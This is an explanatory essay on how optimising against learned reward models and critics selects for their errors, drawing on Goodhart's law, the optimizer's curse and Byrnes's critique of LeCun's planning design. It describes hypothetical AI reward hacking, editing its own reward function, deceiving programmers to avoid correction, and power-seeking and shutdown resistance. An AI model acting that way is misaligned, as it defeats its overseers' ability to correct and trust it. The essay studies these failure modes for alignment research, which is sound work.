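# How optimisation against a learned objective exploits its errors in wide action spaces

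## What does it mean to optimise against a learned objective?

Many AI systems choose what to do by search, which means they generate options, score each one, and keep the one that scores best. In chess, the scoring function comes from the rules, because a computer can check for checkmate. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for "give a helpful answer" or "behave well around people", so engineers collect examples of human judgement and train a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights) to reproduce them. The trained network is a learned objective. It approximates the true objective, which is whatever the designers want.

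The learned objective approximates the true objective better for some options than for others, and the score alone doesn't show which. An option that deserves its high score and one that got it by mistake both rank near the top. A blind spot is a region of options that the learned objective scores much better than the true objective would. Exploitation is the selection of an option because of an error in its score. Ranking options by score is enough to cause it, without any intent to cheat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects the problem to Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Overoptimisation is the paper's term for continuing to optimise past the point where a better learned score means a better true result.

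### A machine that plans

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a design for a machine that makes most of its decisions by search. It is a position paper and leaves many details open, but each part of the design has a name and a separate job, which makes it easy to see where a learned objective fits.

A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts which states would follow from a sequence of actions. A cost module turns each state into a single number, which LeCun likens to discomfort, so lower is better. An actor proposes action sequences and searches for one with a low total cost; the part that searches is the planner. Other systems maximise a reward instead, which is equivalent to a cost with the sign flipped.

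The cost has two components:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

Here $s$ is a state, $IC$ is the intrinsic cost and $TC$ is the trainable critic. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of basic drives. LeCun's examples include a low battery, excessive force on the robot's body, standing upright (for a robot with legs) and "perceiving joy in nearby humans". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a shorter account of the same design, adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. Designers fix the intrinsic cost in advance and the machine cannot change it, which LeCun considers necessary to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour.

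The critic predicts future values of the intrinsic cost so that the planner does not have to simulate every plan to its end. It learns from a memory of past states and their costs. In the simplest version, training reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction for a stored state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on the design, also assigns the influence of culture, norms and other people to the critic. Much of what we ordinarily call decent behaviour would then depend on a learned component.

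To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total, and the process repeats until it settles on a low-cost plan. The machine carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the resulting state, and plans again. Control engineers have used this procedure, called model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the world model and the cost function are learned.

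How the actor alters the sequence depends on the problem. Where small changes in an action produce smooth changes in cost, it can use the gradient to find the direction in which the cost falls fastest, and follow it. Where the choices are discrete, it can search a tree of possibilities. LeCun also describes a fast mode that skips planning and maps a state straight to an action. This mode trains on the planner's solutions, so if the planner tends to favour bad actions, the fast mode would presumably learn to produce them too.

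A search's action space is the set of actions or plans it can reach. A thermostat has a tiny one. An action space is wide when it is large and varied, and extends well beyond the examples used to train the scoring function.

The critic is a learned objective. The other half of the module, the intrinsic cost, is fixed, but it can be learned too, because engineers can train a network, freeze its weights and install it as a permanent part. They wouldn't need to do this for battery charge, which a line of code can read from the meter, but it is hard to see how else they could measure joy in nearby humans.

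### Scores learned from human judgements

A simpler and much more common case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models, the systems behind chatbots. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow questions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. Typically, people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to output a higher number for the answer people would prefer. Lambert notes that this method is now one component of a longer training process. A newer component rewards answers in domains where correctness can be verified, such as mathematics, and so needs no learned model of human preferences in those domains.

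A reward model's training distribution is the range of examples it learned from, including how often each kind appeared. Engineers can estimate the model's error within that range by testing it on labelled examples held back from training. An input unlike the training examples is out of distribution, and good results on the held-back examples are only weak evidence that the model will score it correctly.

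The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n candidate answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. After many rounds, the language model may produce text that it would almost never have produced at the start.

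KL divergence measures that shift. Take an answer from the optimised model, divide its probability under the optimised model by its probability under the original one, and take the logarithm; the KL divergence is the average of that quantity over the optimised model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree completely. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

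which gives 0 for a single candidate, about 5.9 for a thousand and about 10 for sixty thousand. Sixty times as many candidates add only about 4. The figures are not a universal gauge of effort, though: reinforcement learning runs up far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare the two.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) puts the whole task into one line:

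$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\hat r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le K$$

Here $\pi$ is the optimised model, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer. The reward $\hat r$ is learned from a finite number of human comparisons, and $K$ limits how far the model may move from $\pi_0$, on average over prompts. The true reward $r$ does not appear in the formula because nobody can observe it directly. Information about what people want therefore enters the optimisation only through $\hat r$ or the starting model.

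### Three ways for the score to be wrong

A learned objective can be wrong in several ways, which call for different repairs. A thought experiment by Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, helps to separate them. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) asks what it would take to build the social part of LeCun's intrinsic cost. LeCun gives only a few phrases about this part, so Byrnes fills in the steps by guesswork and says so.

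A robot with a camera and a microphone moves about at random. Human raters look at frames of the resulting video and answer five questions on a scale up to ten: is the robot interacting with humans, are nearby humans experiencing joy, is it in the company of humans, is a human praising it, and is a human in pain? A weighted average combines the answers, with pain counted negatively. Engineers train a network, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, to predict this average for any frame. They then freeze the network and include it in the intrinsic cost alongside terms such as hunger, so that a high score lowers the cost.

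Suppose the machine straps people into beds and keeps them on drips of morphine and heroin, and in their delirium they repeatedly thank it for keeping the drip on. The scene could get top marks on every question, because the people are company, joyful, full of praise and free of pain. The goal itself is wrong, since the designers asked about joy and praise when they cared about something else. A conscientious rater who answered the five questions as written might well give the same marks, so more labels and a more accurate network would not help. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is fairly likely. He does not claim that the machine would necessarily do this particular thing, only that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect otherwise.

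A different fault occurs when the model gives the wrong score. In another of Byrnes's examples, the machine learns that films of happy people trigger the Prosociality Score Model. It starts making its own films and finds changes to the image texture that raise the score enormously. Raters who saw the odd texture would not report more joy or company because of it. The questions are the same as before, but the network wrongly predicts how people would answer them.

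One reader objected that LeCun's cost module receives a processed description of the world from perception and the world model, not raw video. LeCun's text supports this. Byrnes replied that this might make the problem milder but saw no reason for it to disappear. It could also make labelling harder, because people would have to rate internal representations that they cannot easily read.

The third possibility is a wrong forecast, where the intrinsic cost would respond correctly to an outcome but the critic predicts that response badly. Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), a chapter in a series on brain-like AI, contrasts a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. If every lie in the machine's memory was caught, a critic that has learned "being caught is costly" fits this record exactly as well as one that has learned "lying is costly". The two critics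 would predict different costs for a plan built on a lie that nobody would detect. If the intrinsic cost would penalise that lie, the first critic's prediction is too low.

The real cost updates the critic only after the machine has acted. Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, points out that complex plans generally depend on the critic's estimate, and that for some plans a later correction is worthless. If the plan was to edit the reward function, there may be nothing left to correct the critic. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they expect taking it to be bad, even though it would be rewarding. Most of us are glad of the mismatch in that case, but a programmer who had written the reward function would find that it no longer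 determined what the agent did.

A little algebra shows how the faults combine. For the outcome of some plan, let $U$ be its value to the designers, $Q$ the rating that careful people would give it on the chosen questions, $R$ the network's score and $V$ the critic's forecast of that score, all on one scale where higher is better. Then

$$V - U = (Q - U) + (R - Q) + (V - R)$$

The brackets represent, in order, the wrong goal, the wrong score and the wrong forecast. A planner that relies on the critic has access only to $V$. Errors of opposite sign could in principle cancel. In the reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes acknowledges this but considers it unlikely and finds nothing in their proposal that would cause it.

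Writers on AI safety often group these problems into two categories. Outer alignment is the match between the reward or cost function and the designers' intentions, so failures of outer alignment include both the wrong goal and the wrong score. Inner alignment is the match between the critic and the reward or cost function. This coarser division is fine for many purposes, but it hides a practical difference. Better data or a more robust network might fix a wrong score but would not fix a wrong goal.

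### Byrnes's argument, step by step

The 2023 reply to LeCun goes on to argue that errors of this kind would be very hard to remove from a capable machine. Byrnes writes it as running prose. Set out as premises, it comes to this:

1. The learned score has errors. The Prosociality Score Model has to extend its ratings from labelled frames to whatever the machine perceives later, and the critic has to extend its forecasts from past costs to plans nobody has tried. Both may be far outside their training distribution.
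2. Search selects for those errors. A planner that looks for the lowest cost is, in effect, looking for anomalies that make a plan seem cheap. Byrnes calls the problem adversarial, with the machine itself as the adversary.
3. Inventive systems have very wide action spaces. Once a machine can invent new technology, its options include actions that might change the world more than anything in history has.
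4. Engineers cannot simply patch the errors that the machine meets there. Having a reproducible example of the failure on a computer would not be enough, because nobody knows how to make a network robust to inputs that are both adversarially chosen and wildly out of distribution.

Byrnes concludes that a machine built on this plan would probably end up with strange motivations that nobody could have predicted beforehand.

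The premise that a search for high scores favours overestimated options is a statistical claim, and it holds for a list of numbers as much as for a robot. The premise about invention makes the problem more than an ordinary engineering one. In a small action space, people could inspect every option near the top of the ranking and remove the absurd ones. This is harder when the system can invent new options. In the chapter on technical alignment, Byrnes describes new ideas as the place where the value function (another name for the critic) is "most out on a limb".

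In the last premise, a patch is a change that excludes a bad behaviour somebody has observed or foreseen. The usual worry about patches, called the nearest unblocked strategy, is that when one option is forbidden, the search moves to the most similar option that the prohibition doesn't cover. Byrnes's *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) adds another reason for doubt, arguing that a sufficiently good planner would foresee the programmers' attempt to correct it and work around them, by deception if necessary. That argument assumes a machine with considerable foresight, which Byrnes's 2023 argument does not need because it would apply even if the machine never resisted. A reader can accept either argument without the other.

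Byrnes also raises a separate objection in the 2023 post. He argues that drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity would give a machine reasons to seek power and resist shutdown, since power helps with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it would be a problem even if every score were accurate.

LeCun's paper mentions cost terms that would serve as safety guardrails, and Byrnes's post considers a penalty for straying from familiar situations, so both allow for limits on the search. The argument applies to systems that choose their actions chiefly by reinforcement learning and search. In the 2026 restatement, Byrnes mostly excludes current language models, arguing that imitation of human text explains far more of their behaviour than either method does. Byrnes lists AMI Labs, LeCun's present company, among the groups trying to build the systems the argument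 does cover.

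## Why does picking the highest score select for errors?

Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and someone estimates the value of each. The estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero, and the errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option and expects its estimated value will on average get 0.85 less. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and found that the shortfall can be substantial in decision analysis, where companies rank projects or investments by estimated value.

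The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent or follow a bell curve. The winning option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, the truly best option's estimate equals its true value on average. No option, including the winner, is worth more than the truly best one. So the winning estimate is on average at least as high as the winner's true value, and it is strictly higher unless the errors never affect which option wins.

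More options make the gap larger. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser, quotes a textbook calculation in which the gap grows from 0.85 standard deviations with three equal options to about two with thirty. Real differences between the options make the gap smaller, because a clearly better option tends to be picked whatever the errors are. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures, which exaggerated how quickly the gap shrinks. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the best option is picked 73% of the time and the average gap is 0.54 standard deviations (the original paper had 0.22). If they lie three standard deviations apart, the average gap is 0.07.

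### The normal case

In most searches the options do differ in value, so the winner owes its score partly to merit and partly to error. The split is easy to work out when both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let $V$ now stand for an option's true value (no longer for the critic's forecast), with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $X$ be an independent error with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. The score is $Y = V + X$. Variances of independent quantities add, so $Y$ has variance $1+s^2$, and the expected score of the best of $n$ options is

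$$E[Y_{\text{best}}] = m\sqrt{1+s^2}$$

where $m$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

To predict $V$ from $Y$, multiply $Y$ by the covariance of the two (here 1) and divide by the variance of $Y$:

$$E[V \mid Y] = \frac{Y}{1+s^2}$$

The search looks only at $Y$, so the same rule applies to the winner. Its expected true value is therefore

$$E[V_{\text{best}}] = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

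For a thousand options, $m$ is about 3.24. If errors vary as much as true values ($s=1$), the winner has an expected score of about 4.6 and an expected true value of about 2.3, so half of its expected score is error. If errors vary three times as much as true values ($s=3$), the expected score rises to about 10.2 and the expected true value falls to about 1.0.

Eric Neyman's essay *How much do you believe your results?* (2023) applies this to a government office that runs two thousand trials of health treatments. With $s=1$, the office should expect a treatment's true effect to be 50% of the measured effect, and with $s=3$ only 10%. The percentage is the same for small and large results, so large results shrink more in absolute terms.

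Picking the top scorer can still be the right decision. When all the errors have the same spread, a higher score still means a higher expected value, so the top-scoring option is the best choice available. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), arguing that the curse lies in the overly optimistic estimate and that the decision itself may be good. A planner that never reports its expected score would lose nothing by overestimating it.

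That reassurance no longer holds when some scores are much less reliable than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate for a good action averages about 12.3. Each bad action has roughly a 37% chance of an estimate above that, and at least one of the five does so about 90% of the time. The highest estimate for a bad action averages about 96, although the action is worth −20.

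Picking the top estimate therefore yields about −17 on average, compared with −5 for picking one of the ten at random, even though every estimate is unbiased.

### Goodhart's curse and its four mechanisms

Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for what happens when an optimiser maximises a proxy for what people value. The search tends to find places where the proxy exceeds the true value, so the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law combine.

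A company that distrusts an estimate can commission another and average the two, but rescoring an answer with a trained reward model doesn't help, because the model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. The "noise" in a learned objective is a fixed pattern of overrated and underrated options. It looks random only because nobody knows in advance which options are overrated and which are underrated.

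*Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy fails under optimisation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple models of these mechanisms and subdivides them.

The regressional mechanism is the one in the normal case above. The score is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score selects for noise as well as for the goal. Garrabrant considers this by far the most benign of the four mechanisms and the hardest to avoid, because it occurs whenever the score differs from the goal. The recommended response is still to pick the highest-scoring option, using a more accurate score if one is available.

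The extremal mechanism is more dangerous. Very high scores may occur only in situations unlike those where people saw the score correlate with the goal. Height is an advantage in basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

In the first, called model insufficiency, the learned relationship is a simplification that fits well only near the examples. Suppose the true value of doing $x$ units of something is $x - x^2/100$, and the examples run from $x=0$ to $x=5$. A learned score equal to $x$ is never off by more than 0.25 in that range, so tests on similar examples would show a good fit. But a search that can reach $x=200$ finds an option with a score of 200 and a true value of −200.

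The other case is a change in regime, where the relationship between the proxy and the goal is different beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underreports wind speed when the wind is stronger than it was designed to measure. Even many accurate readings from calm days would not reveal the problem.

*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier version of the taxonomy that Garrabrant has since replaced, illustrates how little an ordinary correlation guarantees. In its example, the score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and the true value equals the score, except that a score of 1,000 has a true value of 0. The correlation is very strong because only one of the 1,001 points is an exception, but a maximiser will choose that point.

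A related example takes a score and a true value that are correlated normal variables, and removes every point outside a large circle around zero. At first, drawing more points and keeping the one with the highest score improves both the score and the true value. With enough draws, the chosen point approaches the edge of the circle where the score is highest and the true value is zero. The boundary then determines the result, and the correlation no longer matters.

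The causal mechanism arises when somebody changes the score without advancing the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them in the register or a machine edits its own reward function. The adversarial mechanism requires another agent with a different goal. For example, a programmer whose employer pays by the line can write a script that produces thousands of useless lines. The planner that Byrnes calls adversarial need not be an adversary in Garrabrant's sense. Byrnes's strange image textures fit the extremal mechanism better, since the network had presumably seen nothing like them among the labelled frames.

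*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one seems remote from what Goodhart's law originally described. The distinction between regressional and extremal errors is still useful here, because there is a general reason for optimism only about the regressional kind.

### Does harder selection still help?

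The reason for optimism is that $m$ keeps growing with $n$. In the normal case with $s=1$, the highest-scoring of ten options has an expected true value of about 1.1, compared with 2.3 for a thousand options and 3.4 for a million. The gap between score and true value widens, but the true value also rises. On this view, an imperfect proxy makes the search inefficient, and a designer who wants better results should search more options.

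Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa respond to this objection in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). They accept the arithmetic but say that it depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. Under a normal distribution, they become rare extremely fast. Fewer than 1% of the draws that lie at least four standard deviations above the mean also lie at least five above it. An extreme value of either component is therefore very improbable, and the most likely way to reach a high total is to combine a fairly large true value with a fairly large error.

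A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often. Write $\bar F(x)$ for the probability of exceeding $x$. The distribution is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(x)$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{\lambda x}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0$$

When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from a combination of moderate contributions. If true value has a lighter tail than the errors, the options with the highest scores will be options of ordinary value with enormous errors.

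To see how much the two cases differ, suppose true value is normally distributed with variance 1 and the errors have variance 3. In one case the errors are normal, and in the other they follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but heavy-tailed.

| Score of the option | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
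| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

At a score of 2, the heavy-tailed measure is the more informative of the two. Somewhere between 2 and 6, the expected true value of an option stops rising with its score on this measure and starts to fall. An engineer who tested both measures only on ordinary options would probably prefer the heavy-tailed one, even though it fails under strong selection.

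Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state the conditions exactly. They model optimisation as keeping only options whose score exceeds a threshold $t$, and then raise the threshold. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and $V$ has a finite mean. Suppose also that $X$ is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed, and that the tail of $V$ is lighter by more than a linear factor. Precisely, the ratio $\bar F_V(t)/\bar F_X(t)$ must shrink faster than $1/t^p$ for some power $p$ greater than 1. Then

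$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid V+X \ge t] = E[V]$$

In the limit, the selected options are no better than random ones. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" means only that the whole gain disappears. If $V$ has no upper bound and the tail of $X$ falls faster than any exponential (that is, $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ goes to zero), the expected true value instead grows without limit.

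Heavy tails can arise simply from not knowing how noisy each trial was, as in Neyman's office. If half the trials have $s=1$ and half have $s=3$, a result of 2.5 implies an expected quality of about 0.64, while a result of 4.5 implies only about 0.52, because such a high result probably came from a noisy trial. When Neyman lets the noise vary more widely, following a log-normal distribution, expected quality peaks at 0.57 for a result of about 2.8 and falls for higher results, so no result could persuade the office that a treatment belongs in the top quarter.

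A limit on KL divergence may not help against heavy-tailed errors, because a policy can get a very high average score from very rare outputs. Suppose the starting model's answers score above a million with probability $10^{-18}$, and training raises that probability to $10^{-5}$. The average score increases by at least about 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003, and since practically all the answers are the same as before, their average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They do not claim that training would find such a policy, and they think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would grow together.

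Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with each model. They also used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three tests, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A directed search for high-scoring sequences found none that were both extreme enough and probable enough to produce the catastrophic case. These results are only moderately reassuring, because the tests measured the score and not the error itself, and the search covered a tiny fraction of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

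### What if errors depend on true value?

If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, more optimisation would keep helping. But Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall when they optimised hard against reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value, though they allow that the reward models in that experiment may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

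The strongest assumption in the positive results is independence, which means that an option's true value gives no information about how wrong its score is likely to be. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a reason to doubt this for research plans: more ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate. A critical review attached to the post goes further, arguing that a proxy usually tracks the goal in familiar settings and becomes unrelated or even opposed to it elsewhere. For example, a smiling face is decent evidence of a happy person until the world contains more lifelike dummies than people. This is the extremal mechanism again, and independent noise does not describe it.

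An example adapted from Kwa and colleagues shows how little the error has to depend on true value for selection to fail. Let true value be normal with variance 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 get an unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get an exact score. Neither the true values nor the errors are heavy-tailed. An option can score above 10 only if its true value is above 10, or if its true value is between −1 and 1 and its error is at least 9. Both are rare, but the first is far rarer, so nearly all the options above such a threshold are mediocre. However hard the search, the expected true value of the selected option does not rise above 1.

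Dependence between error and value can also make the result worse than a random choice. Thomas and Kwa explain in a reply to a reader that this cannot happen under their assumptions, and that they chose independence to study the regressional mechanism. When errors are independent of value, selecting for a high score never makes the expected value lower than that of a random choice. Yudkowsky's ten actions violate this assumption because the bad actions are the ones with unreliable estimates, so ranking them could yield −17 where a random choice yields −5.

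### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about a value. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, and also specifies how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule combines the two into an adjusted expectation for each option, and the analyst ranks the options by that. For a normal prior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, the adjusted value is

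$$E[V \mid Y] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(Y-\mu)$$

Shrinkage pulls noisier estimates further towards the prior mean. If every option has the same prior and error variance, the ranking stays the same and only the forecast improves. If the error variances differ, the ranking can change. In the example with ten actions, a prior with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15 matches the true values. With this prior, an estimate of 96 with an error standard deviation of 100 shrinks to about −3, while an estimate of 12 with an error standard deviation of 2 stays at about 12, so a good action ranks highest.

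The correction also works outside textbook examples. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, studied product experiments at Meta, where teams launch the changes that test best and then tend to overestimate their effects. They prove that the analyst needs no extra adjustment for having selected the winners if the true effects and the data come from the assumed joint distribution. On 167 experiments that Meta had repeated, ordinary shrinkage towards a common prior reduced the average error by about 12% compared with taking results at face value. Letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments reduced it by about 21%. Both methods had the advantage of many similar past experiments from which to estimate plausible effects.

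Some corrections don't need a prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) constructs estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid given which option won. These give a more reliable estimate of the winner's value but do not by themselves produce a better choice.

The Bayesian version can improve the choice, but only if the prior and the error sizes are about right. Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that all ten estimates have an error of 2. The estimate of 96 then shrinks only to about 94, and the bad action still wins because the correction is itself wrong. A scoring function that marks down options with high estimated uncertainty has the same weakness if some of its scores are badly wrong but have low estimated uncertainty.

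Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional mechanism, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). The usual guarantee assumes that the prior is correct, or at least that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. Demski doubts that any system could meet this condition for the whole outside world, which is far more complicated than any distribution the system could write down. Spreading belief over many candidate objectives does not remove the problem, because an optimiser that maximises their weighted average may sacrifice the true objective to score higher on enough of the others. A commenter on the post pointed out that the loss would be smaller if the true objective falls steeply whenever something important is missing, but a designer would have to know that and build it in.

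Demski thinks calibration would help, meaning that past outcomes reveal no systematic way to adjust the estimates up or down. If options scored at 4 have often turned out to be worth 2, a system can learn to halve those scores. Calibration therefore deals with much of the regressional mechanism. It offers little protection against the extremal one, because the system has little or no data on how options with such high scores turn out.

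## Why does a wider space of actions make the errors matter more?

Byrnes's 2023 reply to LeCun describes a machine that picks its actions from "a very wide possibility space". A space of actions can be wide because it has many options, because each option has many adjustable parts (dimensions), because some options are unlike the training examples, or because there are many ways to reach the same end. A system that learned to design new molecules would probably gain all four kinds of width. But a space can have one kind without the others, and each kind affects the errors differently.

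### What each kind of width contributes

A search with more options is more likely to find one that is badly overrated, as in any selection among noisy scores. Extra options add less to this risk when their errors are similar. For example, a thermostat with settings a thousandth of a degree apart has 10,000 options between 15 and 25 degrees, but a learned comfort score would probably be wrong by about the same amount for neighbouring settings, so the search would get far fewer than 10,000 separate chances to find an overrated one.

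Extra dimensions create combinations that nobody has labelled. Suppose an option consists of thirty yes-or-no choices. There are more than a billion combinations, so a million random examples cover less than 0.1% of them, even though any particular way of making two of the choices appears in about a quarter of the examples.

Small errors can also add up across many dimensions. Suppose 10,000 features of an option have no effect on its true value, but training has left each with a small spurious weight, so that one setting adds 0.01 to the score and the other subtracts 0.01. In a random option these contributions mostly cancel, and the total error is typically about 1. A search that adjusts one feature at a time can move them all to the higher-scoring setting, which produces a total error of 100. It would keep them there even at a loss of 50 in true value. Random testing would almost never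 find this option, because the chance of drawing it is one in $2^{10{,}000}$.

A learned objective makes larger errors on actions further from its training examples, which can happen even in a tiny action space. If a machine has two buttons and nobody pressed one of them while collecting the training data, the learned score for that button is a guess.

The variety of options is harder to quantify than their number. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that aims at human happiness and considers giving people heroin. It could also invent a new drug, pay others to administer heroin, or advertise it. A million slightly different doses would add to the number of options but barely to their variety, since a scoring function that rejects one dose would probably reject the rest. Examples showing that the AI must not inject people are much less useful for scoring an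 advertising campaign than for scoring another dose.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the width of an action space. They trained a system to control the acceleration of some cars in a traffic simulation, and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Smaller steps gave the system more actions to choose from, and as the steps shrank, the true reward fell while the score the system was trained on stayed roughly constant.

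That result comes from one simulation, and the score was a hand-written formula, so the error came from specifying the wrong goal rather than from learning. In their other experiments, more optimisation did not always do harm. They studied nine faulty scores, mostly by varying the size of the network, and five led to a drop in true reward. In one computer game, they trained networks to survive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks also earned more points, because surviving longer earned points.

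### Why a good test score gives little assurance

Suppose a learned objective is exactly right about every option except one in a million, which it overrates by 100 units. Its average error is only 0.0001. A test on 1,000 random options misses the problem with probability $0.999999^{1000}$, or 99.9%. A search over ten million independent draws finds it with probability

$$1 - 0.999999^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

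If ordinary options differ by only a few units, the search will then choose the overrated one.

An engineer who finds no errors in 1,000 sampled options can be 95% confident only that errors affect fewer than about three options in a thousand. The engineer would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million error, which is a lot of work if people have to label them.

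Comparing pairs of answers wouldn't reveal the error either. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two sampled answers is better. This is close to how developers train reward models. In the example, the reward model and the true reward would disagree on at most about two pairs in a million, and this would be true even if the overrating were 100,000 units.

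Engineers can sometimes forecast rare failures from milder ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of a harmful answer for each query in a test sample, then uses extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) to predict the highest risk among $n$ future queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the probability that a single query's risk is at most $\tau$, the probability that the highest risk exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but optimisation changes that distribution. It also needs milder failures that give some indication of how bad the extreme ones are, and the one-in-a-million example has no milder failures.

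### The coverage bound

There is a simple limit on how much optimisation can magnify the average error. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of option $x$ under the training distribution, $\pi(x)$ its probability under the optimised system, and $e(x) = |\hat r(x) - r(x)|$ the absolute error of its score. Let $C$ be the largest value of $\pi(x)/D(x)$. Then

$$E_\pi[e] = \sum_x D(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{D(x)}\,e(x) \;\le\; C\sum_x D(x)\,e(x) = C\,E_D[e]$$

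If optimisation at most doubles the probability of any option, the average error at most doubles. A system that always picks the overrated option raises that option's probability from one in a million to one, so the factor $C$ is a million. The bound on the average error is then $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 100$, which equals the actual error.

For best-of-$n$, $C$ is at most $n$ if the candidates come from the training distribution. The search can return an option $x$ only if $x$ is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $nD(x)$. The table applies this to the same example, assuming that the overrated option wins whenever it appears.

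| Candidates drawn | Chance that the overrated option appears | Average error of the winner | Coverage bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 63 | 100 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 100 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the bound is ten times the largest error that exists, so it is true but useless. When $C$ is huge, a low average error on the training distribution is no longer evidence that the errors on unfamiliar options are small. They may still be small if the network generalises well.

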